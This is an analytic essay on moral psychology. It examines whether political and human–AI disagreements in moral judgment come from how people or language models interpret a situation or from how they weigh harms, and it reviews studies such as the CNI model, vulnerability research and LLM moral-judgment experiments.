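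D also has a second possible meaning, because someone who rejects every harmful act may simply prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with the *CNI model*, named after consequences, norms and inaction. They added stories in which a moral norm calls for action, such as a duty to treat a patient. *Beyond Trolleyology* is a review of the model. It describes a response as the result of up to three steps, known as a processing tree:

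1. With probability C, consequences decide. The participant acts if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise doesn't.
2. If consequences don't decide, the norm does with probability N. The participant then acts if the norm calls for action and doesn't act if the norm forbids it.
3. If neither decides, the participant does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Combining the norm with the balance of benefits and harms gives four kinds of story. Suppose Anna has C = 0.5, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5. In (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of cases, neither the consequences nor the norm determines her response, and she acts half the time. This adds 15 percentage points to every row of the table.

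| Norm | Greater | Probability of acting | Anna believes every story | Anna doubts 40% of the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Benefits | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 65% | 45% |
| Forbids action | Costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 15% | 15% |
| Calls for action | Benefits | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 85% | 65% |
| Calls for action | Costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 35% | 35% |

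When Anna believes every story, a researcher can recover her parameters from her answers. Under either norm, her probability of acting is 50 points higher when the benefits exceed the costs than when the costs are greater, so C is 0.5. When the costs are greater, her probability of acting is 20 points higher under a norm that calls for action than under one that forbids it, so N is 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In the 30% of cases that neither consequences nor norms decide, she acts half the time, so I is 0.5.

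In the last column, Anna doubts the benefits in 40% of the stories that state large ones, and treats those stories as if the costs were greater. In the first row, she therefore acts in 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 15 = 45% of cases. The researcher now estimates C as 0.3, N as 0.20 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29 and I as 0.7. Anna appears less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and more inclined to do nothing, although her parameters haven't changed.

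Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the problem either. The model has three parameters to fit four probabilities, which leaves one relationship to test: larger benefits should raise the probability of acting by the same amount under both norms. In Anna's case, they raise it by 30 points under each. The model would fit badly if she doubted only the stories in which the norm forbids action, because larger benefits would then raise her probability of acting by 30 points in those stories and by 50 in the others.

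Uncertainty about outcomes makes people less willing to sacrifice someone. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study in which participants were less in favour of a sacrifice when told its results "might" happen than when told they "will" happen. People may discount uncertain benefits (which might change C), rely more on rules to reduce uncertainty (N), or worry more about possible losses (I). But Anna's doubts about benefits changed all three estimates, so a higher I wouldn't prove that people had become more reluctant to act.

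Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have objected to the CNI model, arguing that participants may not see the norms and consequences in a story as the researchers intended. The model also assumes that each parameter stays the same across all four kinds of story. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer let participants skip a dilemma, which gave them extra data to test this assumption, and found that it failed. A difference between two people's estimates of C therefore doesn't establish that they give consequences different weights.

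Researchers could reduce the problem by asking Anna after each story whether she expects the benefits to exceed the costs, then classifying the stories by her answers. In the stories she believes, she acts 65% of the time when the norm forbids acting, so the estimate of C returns to 0.5. But if she says she believes in a benefit because she has already decided to act, this procedure will overestimate C.

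## Do political opponents see different harms or value them differently?

Liberals and conservatives in the United States disagree about whether it is wrong to detain undocumented immigrants, burn the flag or refuse to arrange flowers for a gay wedding. Psychologists have two well-known theories of why. One is that political opponents see different harms, which is a difference in construal. The other is that they care about different things, which is a difference in weights.

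The *theory of dyadic morality*, developed by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, holds that an act seems immoral to the extent that an intentional agent seems to damage a vulnerable victim (the two form the "dyad"). On this view, conservatives who condemn flag burning see it hurting someone or something, and liberals who tolerate it don't.

The second, *moral foundations theory*, comes from Haidt and several colleagues. It lists five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or "sanctity"). Landy (2016) explains in *Representations of moral violations* that the theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. Conservatives tend to endorse the binding foundations more than liberals do.

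Dyadic morality doesn't imply the construal thesis. In this theory, moral judgment depends on broken norms and negative feelings as well as perceived harm, so two people who see the same harm might still disagree. According to the theory, seeing harm in an act leads people to condemn it, and condemning it also leads them to see harm in it. The theory therefore predicts that political opponents will report different harms even when seeing different harms didn't cause their disagreement.

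### Who seems especially vulnerable?

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) describe twelve studies of what they call *assumptions of vulnerability*, beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm or mistreatment. They conclude that liberals and conservatives share a morality based on harm but disagree about who the victims are. The detailed figures here come from Womick and colleagues' earlier manuscript, which covers eight main studies.

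Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they saw various targets as "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimization. The researchers added "especially" because nearly everyone agrees that anyone can be hurt. The ratings fell into four clusters. The table gives the average ratings from a sample of 932 Americans. It also gives the correlation between each rating and conservatism in that sample and in a second sample of 1,832 religious Americans. A negative correlation means that liberals saw more vulnerability.

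| Cluster | Targets | Average rating | Correlation, first sample | Correlation, religious sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| The Othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| The Powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| The Divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

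The two sides differ less than these correlations might suggest. Womick told Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that people on the far left and the far right both rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The gap was huge on the far left and small on the far right.

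Perceived vulnerability may not fully explain moral disagreements between political opponents. A conservative may rate immigrants as more vulnerable than state troopers but still think insulting a trooper is worse than detaining an immigrant. That person might believe that detention is lawful or protects others, and neither belief is about how vulnerable immigrants are.

### How much of the political gap remains

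In one study, 400 Americans judged six scenarios. The researchers expected liberals to be more troubled by three of them: long detention of illegal immigrants at the border, a florist refusing to work with a gay couple, and Congress removing environmental protections. They expected conservatives to be more troubled by the other three, which involved a burned flag, a defaced Bible, and state troopers losing their jobs after using excessive force on a disrespectful teenager.

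The table shows how many standard deviations condemnation changed when conservatism rose by one standard deviation. The second column adjusts for how vulnerable participants thought the targets were.

| Scenarios | Conservatism alone | Adjusted for vulnerability | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, gay couple, environment | −0.47 | −0.29 | 62% |
| Troopers, flag, Bible | 0.39 | 0.26 | 67% |

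So nearly two-thirds of the link between politics and moral judgment remained. (The manuscript also says that conservatism alone explained 31% and 21% of the variation. If it was the only predictor, coefficients of 0.47 and 0.39 imply 22% and 15%, so the model may have included something else.)

Random noise in the vulnerability ratings probably explains only a little of the remainder. Even if the ratings' reliability were only 0.8, correcting for the noise would lower the first adjusted figure from 0.29 to about 0.24, which is still half of the original link.

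Unmeasured differences in how people interpret detention could explain more of the disagreement. Participants rated how vulnerable immigrants are, not how much detention hurts them or what would happen without it. Someone could think immigrants are extremely vulnerable and still believe detention centres treat them decently.

The ratings of the trooper scenario are also ambiguous. Participants rated how immoral the whole scenario was, which could refer to the teenager's behaviour, the troopers' use of force or the judge's decision to fire them. Two people who took opposite sides could therefore give it the same high rating.

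Another of the studies comes closer to testing whether liberals and conservatives give vulnerability the same weight. In it, 381 people rated 20 targets, including babies, frogs, corporations and convicted criminals, on how vulnerable they were, how immoral it was to hurt them, and how much they deserved moral protection. When perceived vulnerability rose by one standard deviation, moral concern rose by 0.48, and this relationship didn't differ reliably between left and right. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.07. If that interval is on the same scale as the 0.48, someone one standard deviation more conservative than average would give vulnerability a weight between about 0.46 and 0.55.

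This supports one part of the construal thesis, that everyone gives vulnerability a similar weight. But people could still give different weights to loyalty or authority, or have different thresholds. The questions were also very similar, so someone who has just agreed that frogs are "especially vulnerable to mistreatment" will probably agree that it is "especially immoral" to hurt them, whatever their politics.

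### Are vulnerability ratings better predictors than the foundations?

Researchers usually measure the moral foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It asks people how much they agree with various principles and how relevant certain concerns are to their moral judgments, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority.

In the sample of 932, Womick and colleagues tested whether adding vulnerability ratings to conservatism and the questionnaire improved predictions of moral judgments. Participants judged two new scenarios for each cluster, such as someone burning a Bible for fun or reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police. The vulnerability ratings explained an additional 10% of the variation in judgments about the Environment, 5% for the Othered, 4% for the Divine and only 2% for the Powerful, where the scenarios were about respect for authority.

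The published article makes the stronger claim that vulnerability usually explains the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations do. Dolan describes a study in which 484 people gave their views on eight political issues, including transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance. On issues about the environment and marginalized groups, vulnerability ratings predicted people's views much better than the foundations did.

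Part of this advantage may come from asking a more specific question. How vulnerable someone thinks transgender people are should predict their views on transgender rights better than how much they value compassion in general. A fair comparison would need equally specific questions about values, such as how much weight to give a transgender person's distress relative to another person's discomfort.

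In a further study, 403 people rated only abstract definitions of the four clusters, with no mention of immigrants or police officers. Liberals and conservatives still differed in the same ways, which suggests that the political differences in vulnerability ratings aren't just reactions to a few provocative words. It doesn't show that the abstract ratings would also be better predictors than the foundations.

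Womick and colleagues also object that using the questionnaire to explain moral differences means explaining them by other moral differences. If people report on it whether they condemn acts that violate purity, their answers will naturally predict what they say about sex and religion. This is a good objection to treating the questionnaire as an explanation, but it doesn't show that liberals and conservatives give the foundations equal weight.

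The correlations in the manuscript suggest that political opponents' differences in values aren't fully explained by whom they see as vulnerable, at least in their answers to the questionnaire. Conservatism correlated at 0.56 with the binding foundations and at −0.32 with care and fairness. Adjusting for all four vulnerability ratings would weaken these correlations to about 0.38 and −0.16. So some of the apparent difference in values goes along with a difference in who seems vulnerable, but half or more of it doesn't.

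### Changing how vulnerable someone seems

These correlations can't show whether perceived vulnerability changes moral judgments. To test this, Womick and colleagues told 506 people about the chief executive of an investment bank who is walking to her car after work, when it is almost dark. A homeless man asks her for money, and she hurries by, though she has plenty. One group first wrote about how the chief executive could be vulnerable, another wrote about how the homeless man could be, and a control group wrote nothing.

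| Average rating | Wrote about her | Control | Wrote about him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of chief executives (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| Wrongness of her behaviour (1–7) | 3.85 | 4.34 | 4.38 |

Writing about the chief executive's vulnerability made her refusal seem less wrong, by about a third of a standard deviation. Writing about the homeless man's vulnerability made almost no difference compared with the control group. (Dolan's article says it made her refusal seem significantly more wrong, but in the manuscript this is true only compared with the group that wrote about her.) Participants already thought homeless people were very vulnerable, so there was little room to raise their ratings of vulnerability.

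The experiment is good evidence that writing about someone's vulnerability can change moral judgments, though not necessarily by changing how much harm people see. People who write about the dangers facing a woman alone in a dark garage may conclude that she hurried past the homeless man because she was afraid. That gives her a better motive without changing how much he needs help. The vulnerability ratings statistically accounted for about 0.25 points of the 0.53-point difference between the two writing groups, so much of the effect may have come through beliefs like this one about her motive.

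It also leaves the political question open, because liberals and conservatives might both judge the chief executive more gently after thinking about her vulnerability and still disagree as much as before.

### Abstract values and concrete acts

People who answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire differently may not weigh moral concerns differently either. When asked about a lack of respect for authority, one person may picture a teenager swearing at a teacher and another a nurse questioning a doctor's orders. They could give different answers even if they would agree about both incidents. Ragsdale found this kind of problem with values such as equality.

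*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* tested whether answers depend on which political group people have in mind. Conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did even when the questions were about a politically moderate group. This suggests the difference doesn't arise only because each side pictures its own authorities. But when the questions were about a conservative group, conservatives endorsed care more than liberals did, the reverse of the usual pattern. They may have seen more harm to people like themselves or given the same harm more weight.

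In *Competing moral minds*, Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025) measured moral disagreement among American adults in two other ways. In all six tests, the left and right differed less than the questionnaire suggests. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants who answered as a "typical" liberal or conservative also exaggerated the differences, though they got the direction right.

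Johnston and colleagues found smaller differences in moral principle, so construal could explain more of political disagreement. But they still found some differences, and even a small difference in weights contradicts the construal thesis.

Landy describes a study by Scott Clifford and colleagues in which people judged short descriptions of violations of each moral foundation. More conservative participants judged violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more harshly, while politics made little difference to judgments of care and fairness violations. Everyone read the same descriptions, so people weren't just thinking of different examples of an abstract principle. But they could still have seen different amounts of harm in the same act.

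Landy's own research suggests that political opponents do see different harms. He found that political orientation predicted how much intrinsic harm people saw in violations of the binding foundations, as well as how wrong they thought the violations were. "Intrinsic" here means that the act would hurt others even in a culture that accepted it. Landy expected conservatives to be more likely than liberals to see this kind of harm in privately calling your boss an idiot.

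Dyadic morality predicts that political opponents see harm in different acts, but Landy interprets this pattern differently. He thinks people differ in which acts they classify as moral violations, and that they associate those acts with harm. On his account, conservatives might see more harm in insulting a boss because they regard it as a moral matter. His studies don't establish whether people see the harm first or classify the act as a moral violation first.

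The average ratings in his third study, on scales from 1 to 9, also count against the idea that wrongness simply follows perceived harm.

| Foundation violated | Wrongness | Intrinsic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.25 | 5.77 |
| Fairness | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| Authority | 5.42 | 5.13 |
| Loyalty | 5.54 | 4.80 |
| Sanctity | 5.68 | 4.93 |

Landy chose acts that people in earlier tests had considered about equally wrong. If wrongness depended only on harm, the acts should have seemed about equally harmful too. Instead, people saw the most harm in violations of care but thought violations of sanctity were the most wrong. Landy asked about intrinsic harm, which may have excluded some harms participants had in mind, such as distress that an act causes only because a community disapproves of it. The result would also be consistent with the construal thesis if everyone gave sanctity the same extra weight,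 but it does suggest that people give weight to something other than harm.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies of moral dilemmas using the CNI model, which estimates how much people's responses depend on consequences, moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but the two groups didn't differ in their sensitivity to norms. This is surprising if conservatives care more about rules in general.

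The difference in sensitivity to consequences might mean that liberals give them more weight, or that conservatives are more likely to doubt the stated outcomes. Doubt alone doesn't fit the results perfectly, because it should also make conservatives seem less sensitive to norms and more inclined to do nothing. But those changes could have been too small to detect. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need to ask participants what they expected to happen.

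### Does harm come before the verdict?

Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward argued in 2014 that people see harm even in acts that researchers call harmless. In their experiments, people connected such acts with victims and suffering without needing time to think up a justification. This is evidence against some accounts of moral dumbfounding, which treat all mentions of harm as excuses that people invent afterwards.

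But Gray and his colleagues explained these results by saying that the mind fills in a missing victim once an act seems wrong. If so, the judgment that an act is wrong helps produce the perception of harm, however quickly this happens.

Another difficulty is that harm may predict moral judgments partly because people are thinking of *unjust* harm. A dentist can cause considerable pain without doing anything wrong, and a colleague can treat you unjustly by taking credit for your work even if you suffer little. *Which Appraisals Are Foundational to Moral Judgment?*, by Jared Piazza and colleagues, reports four studies in which perceived injustice predicted judgments of wrongness better than perceived suffering did.

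This counts against explaining wrongness by suffering alone, but injustice is a poor substitute. Calling something "unjust" is already a moral criticism, so it would be surprising if it didn't predict calling it "wrong". The judgment rests partly on descriptive facts, such as who did the work and who agreed to share the credit. But people who accept all of these facts might still disagree about whether taking the credit was unjust, just as they might about whether it was wrong.

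The vulnerability questions have the same problem, a version of the worry about triviality. Womick and colleagues say that vulnerability isn't inherently moral, since the fact that children are easy to hurt is neither good nor bad. That seems right for the question about harm. But "mistreatment" means treating someone badly, and "victimization" suggests that someone has wronged the victim. According to the manuscript itself, people use these terms for suffering that comes from being "treated unjustly". Someone who thinks it is right to detain illegal immigrants may agree with opponents about everything that happens to the people inside, but deny that detention is mistreatment.

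Calling someone a victim can also express approval. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) point out that people typically see victims as more virtuous than others. A participant who sympathises with the police might therefore call them vulnerable to victimization partly to show support.

Womick and colleagues' study of sacred objects illustrates the ambiguity. They asked 396 people to rate, again from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various things were and to what extent each was alive or had a mind.

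| | Vulnerability | Aliveness |
|---|---|---|
| A baby and a five-year-old child | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| The American flag and the Bible | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| A frying pan and a block of concrete | 1.36 | 1.06 |

Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as both more vulnerable and more alive than liberals did. Womick and colleagues infer that calling these objects vulnerable isn't just a metaphor. But participants rated them as only slightly more alive than a frying pan, though much more vulnerable. Beliefs about aliveness accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing these objects as vulnerable. Many participants may have meant that people often treat flags and Bibles disrespectfully, which can be true even if these objects can't suffer.

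Another study used an indirect measure to check whether people were just justifying their political views. A word such as "rainforest" flashed on a screen, followed by a Chinese character, and 278 participants guessed whether the character stood for something vulnerable. The word was meant to influence their guesses unintentionally. The guesses correlated at 0.31 to 0.45 with explicit ratings of the same clusters, but were less strongly linked to conservatism than those ratings were. For the Othered, the correlation with conservatism was −0.15, compared with −0.43 for the explicit ratings, and for the Divine it wasn't statistically reliable.

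This makes it less likely that people invented their explicit ratings on the spot, but it doesn't show that they formed their beliefs about vulnerability before their moral views. Someone who has sympathised with immigrants for years may associate them with vulnerability just as quickly as someone whose sympathy came from learning about the dangers they face.

It would help to ask liberals and conservatives more descriptive questions, such as how many of 100 people detained for a month will need treatment for an injury, how many will become depressed, and how many would otherwise have missed their court hearings. Supporters of detention could give the same answers as opponents without giving up their view. Researchers could then show both sides the same reliable figures and ask again whether the detention was wrong. Any remaining disagreement would point to different weights or thresholds,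 unless the two sides still pictured something else differently, such as whether the guards were cruel or the detainees had knowingly broken the law.

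## How can interpretation and weight be separated in a language model's answers?

Someone who has just condemned an act can't then describe it as if they had never judged it. This is less of a problem with a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a given text. It normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so researchers can ask in one conversation how much an act hurt somebody and in another how wrong it was, without either answer influencing the other. Baxley and colleagues couldn't do this with their participants, who judged each act before they described the victim's feelings.

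Here, a model's construal is the description it gives of a case, and its weights are how much its verdict changes when that description changes. Both can be useful measurements whether or not the model understands a story the way a person does.

### A procedure and an example

Suppose a manager reads an employee's private messages and tells the team about them. On average, people rate its wrongness 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, while a model rates it 3.2. A researcher wants to know how much of the 1.6-point gap comes from interpretation.

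The researcher first asks for the model's interpretation and its verdict in separate conversations. In some, the model rates from 0 to 10 how much the employee suffered, how far the manager caused the suffering, how far the manager intended it, and how likely the employee was to find out. In others, it rates only wrongness. Its answers vary from run to run, so the researcher repeats every question and averages the results. The interpretation questions should ask about cause rather than responsibility or blame, because "responsible" is already partly a moral term. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories that distinguish the three, since a person can cause an outcome without being responsible for it.

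Next, the researcher varies the features of the story independently to estimate the model's weights. The employee is either upset for an afternoon or leaves the job, and the manager wants either to humiliate the employee or to warn the team. Suppose the worse outcome raises the model's harm rating by 5 points and its wrongness rating by 2. If the other construal ratings stay the same, the weight on harm is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. Dividing by the change in the harm rating avoids the product problem. Suppose the same calculation gives a weight of 0.3 for intent. If the worse outcome also makes the manager seem more malicious, the researcher needs a regression on all the construal ratings together. Because one model can answer every version hundreds of times, the researcher can estimate the weights of a single judge, whereas most studies of people can estimate only a group's average.

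Finally, the researcher gives the model people's interpretation of the situation and asks for its verdict again. In this invented example, people and the model agree about cause and likelihood.

| | Harm | Intent | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with its own construal | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Model with the human construal | 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| People | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |

The model's verdict moves by 1.4 points, so 1.4 of the 1.6 points came from interpretation. The estimated weights predict the same movement (0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4). The other 0.2 could come from the weights, the threshold, or an unmeasured part of the interpretation. If the verdict had moved by only 0.5, the model might not have adopted the human interpretation, and the researcher should ask it for its harm and intent ratings again.

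How much interpretation accounts for depends on whose weights we use, as it does with the gap between two groups. If people's weights match the model's except for a weight of 0.35 on intent, people would rate the act 3.3 with the model's construal, and interpretation would account for 1.5 points.

It is better to give the model the human construal as a description of what people pictured, such as an employee who sleeps badly for two weeks, because a rating like "Harm: 6 out of 10" may mean something different to the model than to people. If the prompt attributes this description to human raters, the model might infer that they condemned the manager and copy their verdict. The extra text could also change the verdict by itself. To check this, the researcher can give the model its own construal in the same format, which should leave its verdict at 3.2. If the verdict rises to 3.6, then 0.4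 of the 1.4 points came from merely mentioning the harm.

Predicting answers from the weights also assumes that the weights add up. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had ten models choose which of two people was morally better, first with each person described by one act and then by two. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The summed ratings of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the pairs. But in all ten models, a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked a person with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. The average lead was 35 points, or about a 55% chance of winning a comparison under the usual Elo formula. So adding is a decent approximation for models, as it was for the people in Cushman's experiments,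 but weights estimated from mild versions of a story may not hold for extreme ones.

### Early experiments with models

Researchers have often varied the stories without measuring how they were interpreted. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. They asked the same question of models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Two experts labeled each story for factors such as personal force, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether it would have happened anyway. The effect of a factor was the average approval of stories with it minus the average approval of stories without it.

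People approved less of harm that involved personal force, and among the models only GPT-4 and ChatGPT did the same. People also generally prefer harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but no model clearly did. Nie and colleagues conclude that models weigh the factors differently from people, but their figures combine the effects of how a model interprets a story and how much weight it gives each factor. A model may treat means and side effects alike because it gives intention little weight, or because its interpretation of the story doesn't distinguish them. The stories with and without a factor could also differ in other ways.

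The researchers also ran two smaller checks on construal. In the first, they gave a version of GPT-3.5 some examples and asked it to identify the factors in the moral stories. It was right 71% of the time, but each factor had only two possible values, so guessing would be right about half the time and the model may still have misread many of the stories. In the second, they took ten moral stories on which each of four models had disagreed with the human answer, and checked the models' explanations for factual mistakes. They found none for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo, two for Claude and three for an older, smaller model. Gross misreading therefore doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's disagreements with people. Subtler differences in interpretation still could, because a model can correctly repeat that a man's body stops the trolley and still rate his death as less intended than people would.

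Nie and colleagues also told models to answer as particular characters, such as a liberal activist. On the moral stories, agreement with people differed by 18.6 percentage points between the characters that agreed most and least. On a separate set of stories about who caused an outcome, the difference was 5.5 points. We would expect this pattern if playing a character changed how the model weighs moral considerations more than how it interprets the stories. However, the two figures come from different stories and different versions of GPT-3.5.

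Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring interpretation and weight separately in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, because they asked about intention as well as permissibility. In one of their stories, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. Across versions, this loss is either a means or a side effect, it either would or would not happen anyway, and Noor either does the renovation or fails to stop a colleague from doing it. One hundred people rated ten such scenarios, as did GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

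People and both models rated harm as more intended and less permissible when it was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Whether Noor acted or failed to act made no clear difference to the models' permissibility ratings. (The same was supposedly true of people, but the printed interval suggests that they found acts slightly *more* permissible than omissions.)

The intention ratings capture one part of how someone interprets a situation, and their correlation with permissibility ratings roughly measures how much weight intention gets. This correlation was weaker in both models than in people, so the models may have given intention less weight. But the models often rated intention as neutral or gave it the lowest rating, and ratings that barely vary can't correlate strongly with permissibility. The researchers also asked people, but not the models, how bad the harm was, so a difference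 in perceived harm could explain some of the differences in permissibility ratings.

### The same verdict shift, two explanations

Three newer studies test how models' verdicts respond to context, but none of them measures construal.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. Some variations spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family or friends. The researchers tested 22 models on these dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them.

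Most of the models' shifts were towards breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted by 12 points when the victims were close to them, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefit was explicit, but most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit. Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to the changes.

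These shifts can reflect changes in both interpretation and weight. If a story mentions terrified screams, the model might rate the hostages' suffering as greater, or it might give the same suffering more weight. Stating a benefit explicitly could make the plan seem more likely to work. Replacing strangers with family looks more like a change in weight, since the number of people in danger stays the same, but the model may also expect more grief. Asking each model how much the hostages suffer and how likely the plan is to succeed, before and after the change, would help distinguish these explanations.

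One of their results bears on whether models differ in their weights or their thresholds. Models that rarely chose to break a rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as far, on average, as models that did so more often. This fits the idea that models have different thresholds but respond similarly to the changes. It isn't conclusive, because equal changes in probability can come from unequal changes in the underlying score.

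*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied the severity of a crime together with the witness's relationship to the offender. The crime has four levels of severity, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. In the assault stories, the crime ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. For each case, six models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether they would report it themselves.

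In all six models, reporting became more likely as the crime got worse and less likely as the relationship got closer. But when the question was about what is right, the typical rate of reporting was above 90% in every model, and closeness made little difference. Closeness made much more difference when the models predicted what people do. The models' own decisions were more similar to their answers about what is right than to these predictions.

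Comparing answers to the different questions gives some indirect information about interpretation. Closeness affects the models' predictions, so they aren't simply ignoring who committed the crime, and its small effect on rightness could come from a low weight. But closeness could also have a substantial weight that yes-or-no answers don't show. If the case for reporting is far above the threshold for a "yes", a friendship could cancel half of it without changing any answers. Ratings from 1 to 7 would be more likely to reveal such an effect.

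*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models' verdicts across six languages. On a set of dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models' agreement with those speakers (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores again reflect interpretation and weight together, and they also depend on how the native speakers judge. The models may misread the Hindi stories, or they may read them correctly but weigh the details differently from Hindi speakers.

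Farid and colleagues also used regressions to test how a story's moral vocabulary predicts the verdict. Words associated with care predicted that a model would permit an act in four of the six languages for translated stories, but in none for native dilemmas. These coefficients are weights on words, which can be a poor guide to what happens in a story. A story can mention a hospital without anyone suffering, or describe a cruel act without emotional vocabulary. Researchers could instead take a model's interpretation of the English version of a story, supply it in Hindi, and see whether the Hindi verdict changes to match the English one.

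### A whistleblower's motives

Two 2026 studies measure something like a construal alongside the verdict. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who finds out that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much higher each rating was on average, for the smaller human sample and for the models, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

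| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | 1.23 | 1.12 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 0.62 | 2.61 |
| Duty | 2.55 | 1.74 | 3.62 | 4.95 | 0.62 | 3.93 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | 1.74 | 2.60 | 2.15 | 0.65 | 3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | 0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.38 |

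DeepSeek-V3's character ratings rose almost exactly as much as people's did, but unlike people, the model attributed the report to a wish to help. So similar verdicts are poor evidence of similar construals. This is consistent with the construal thesis, which allows different construals to lead to the same verdict.

A difference in weights is a bigger problem for applying the thesis to models. For each extra point of hostility, people rated the doctor's character about 0.14 points lower, while the change in most models' ratings ranged from a 0.07-point drop to a 0.01-point rise. The practical effect is still small. The models' hostility ratings averaged 1.07 points lower than people's, a gap that corresponds to about 0.15 points of moral character at the human weight and at most about 0.07 at the weights of most models.

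Wu and Dreher warn against reading these coefficients as evidence of how either judge reached a verdict. The models rated motives and character in a single response, so a favourable verdict could have affected the motive ratings, or the other way round. Asking for the ratings in separate conversations would remove this problem. The models also gave many ratings at the top of the scale, which can distort the estimated weights. The researchers did not give the models the human motive ratings and ask again about the doctor's character, which would directly test how much of the difference comes from interpretation.

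### Responsible, but equally entitled to a kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models and people can differ in the weight they give a consideration. In the study's stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has a healthy past, while Patient B's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. The researchers tested 12 models and ran seven of them with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

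On a five-point scale, people rated Patient B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour at 4.42, and the models averaged 4.43. But 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models did so in 9% of cases with extended reasoning and 25% without it. The models mostly chose to decide at random. They rated deciding based on Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, versus 3.9).

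The models' earlier answers were included in their input, so they might have balanced a harsh judgment with a generous one. Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by asking each question in isolation, and the results were qualitatively the same.

The interpretations match less closely than 4.42 and 4.43 suggest, though. Those averages come from stories that varied whether Patient B had continued or stopped the behaviour, while the choice about the kidney came from a different set, which varied what Patient B knew about the risks. Both averages are also near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. The models also gave lower ratings than people did for whether Patient B was at fault for missing out on the kidney. Fault is partly a moral judgment, but the models may also have interpreted Patient B as having less control over the addiction.

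Comparing the same models with and without extended reasoning is more informative. In five of the seven model families tested both ways, extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings, which on the whole brought them closer to people's. If low responsibility ratings were why the models chose at random, higher ratings should have led them to give the kidney to Patient A more often. They didn't, and if anything the models chose at random more often. This resembles giving a model the human interpretation and finding that its verdict doesn't change. However, extended reasoning could also have changed other things, such as how much the models drew on medical ethics.

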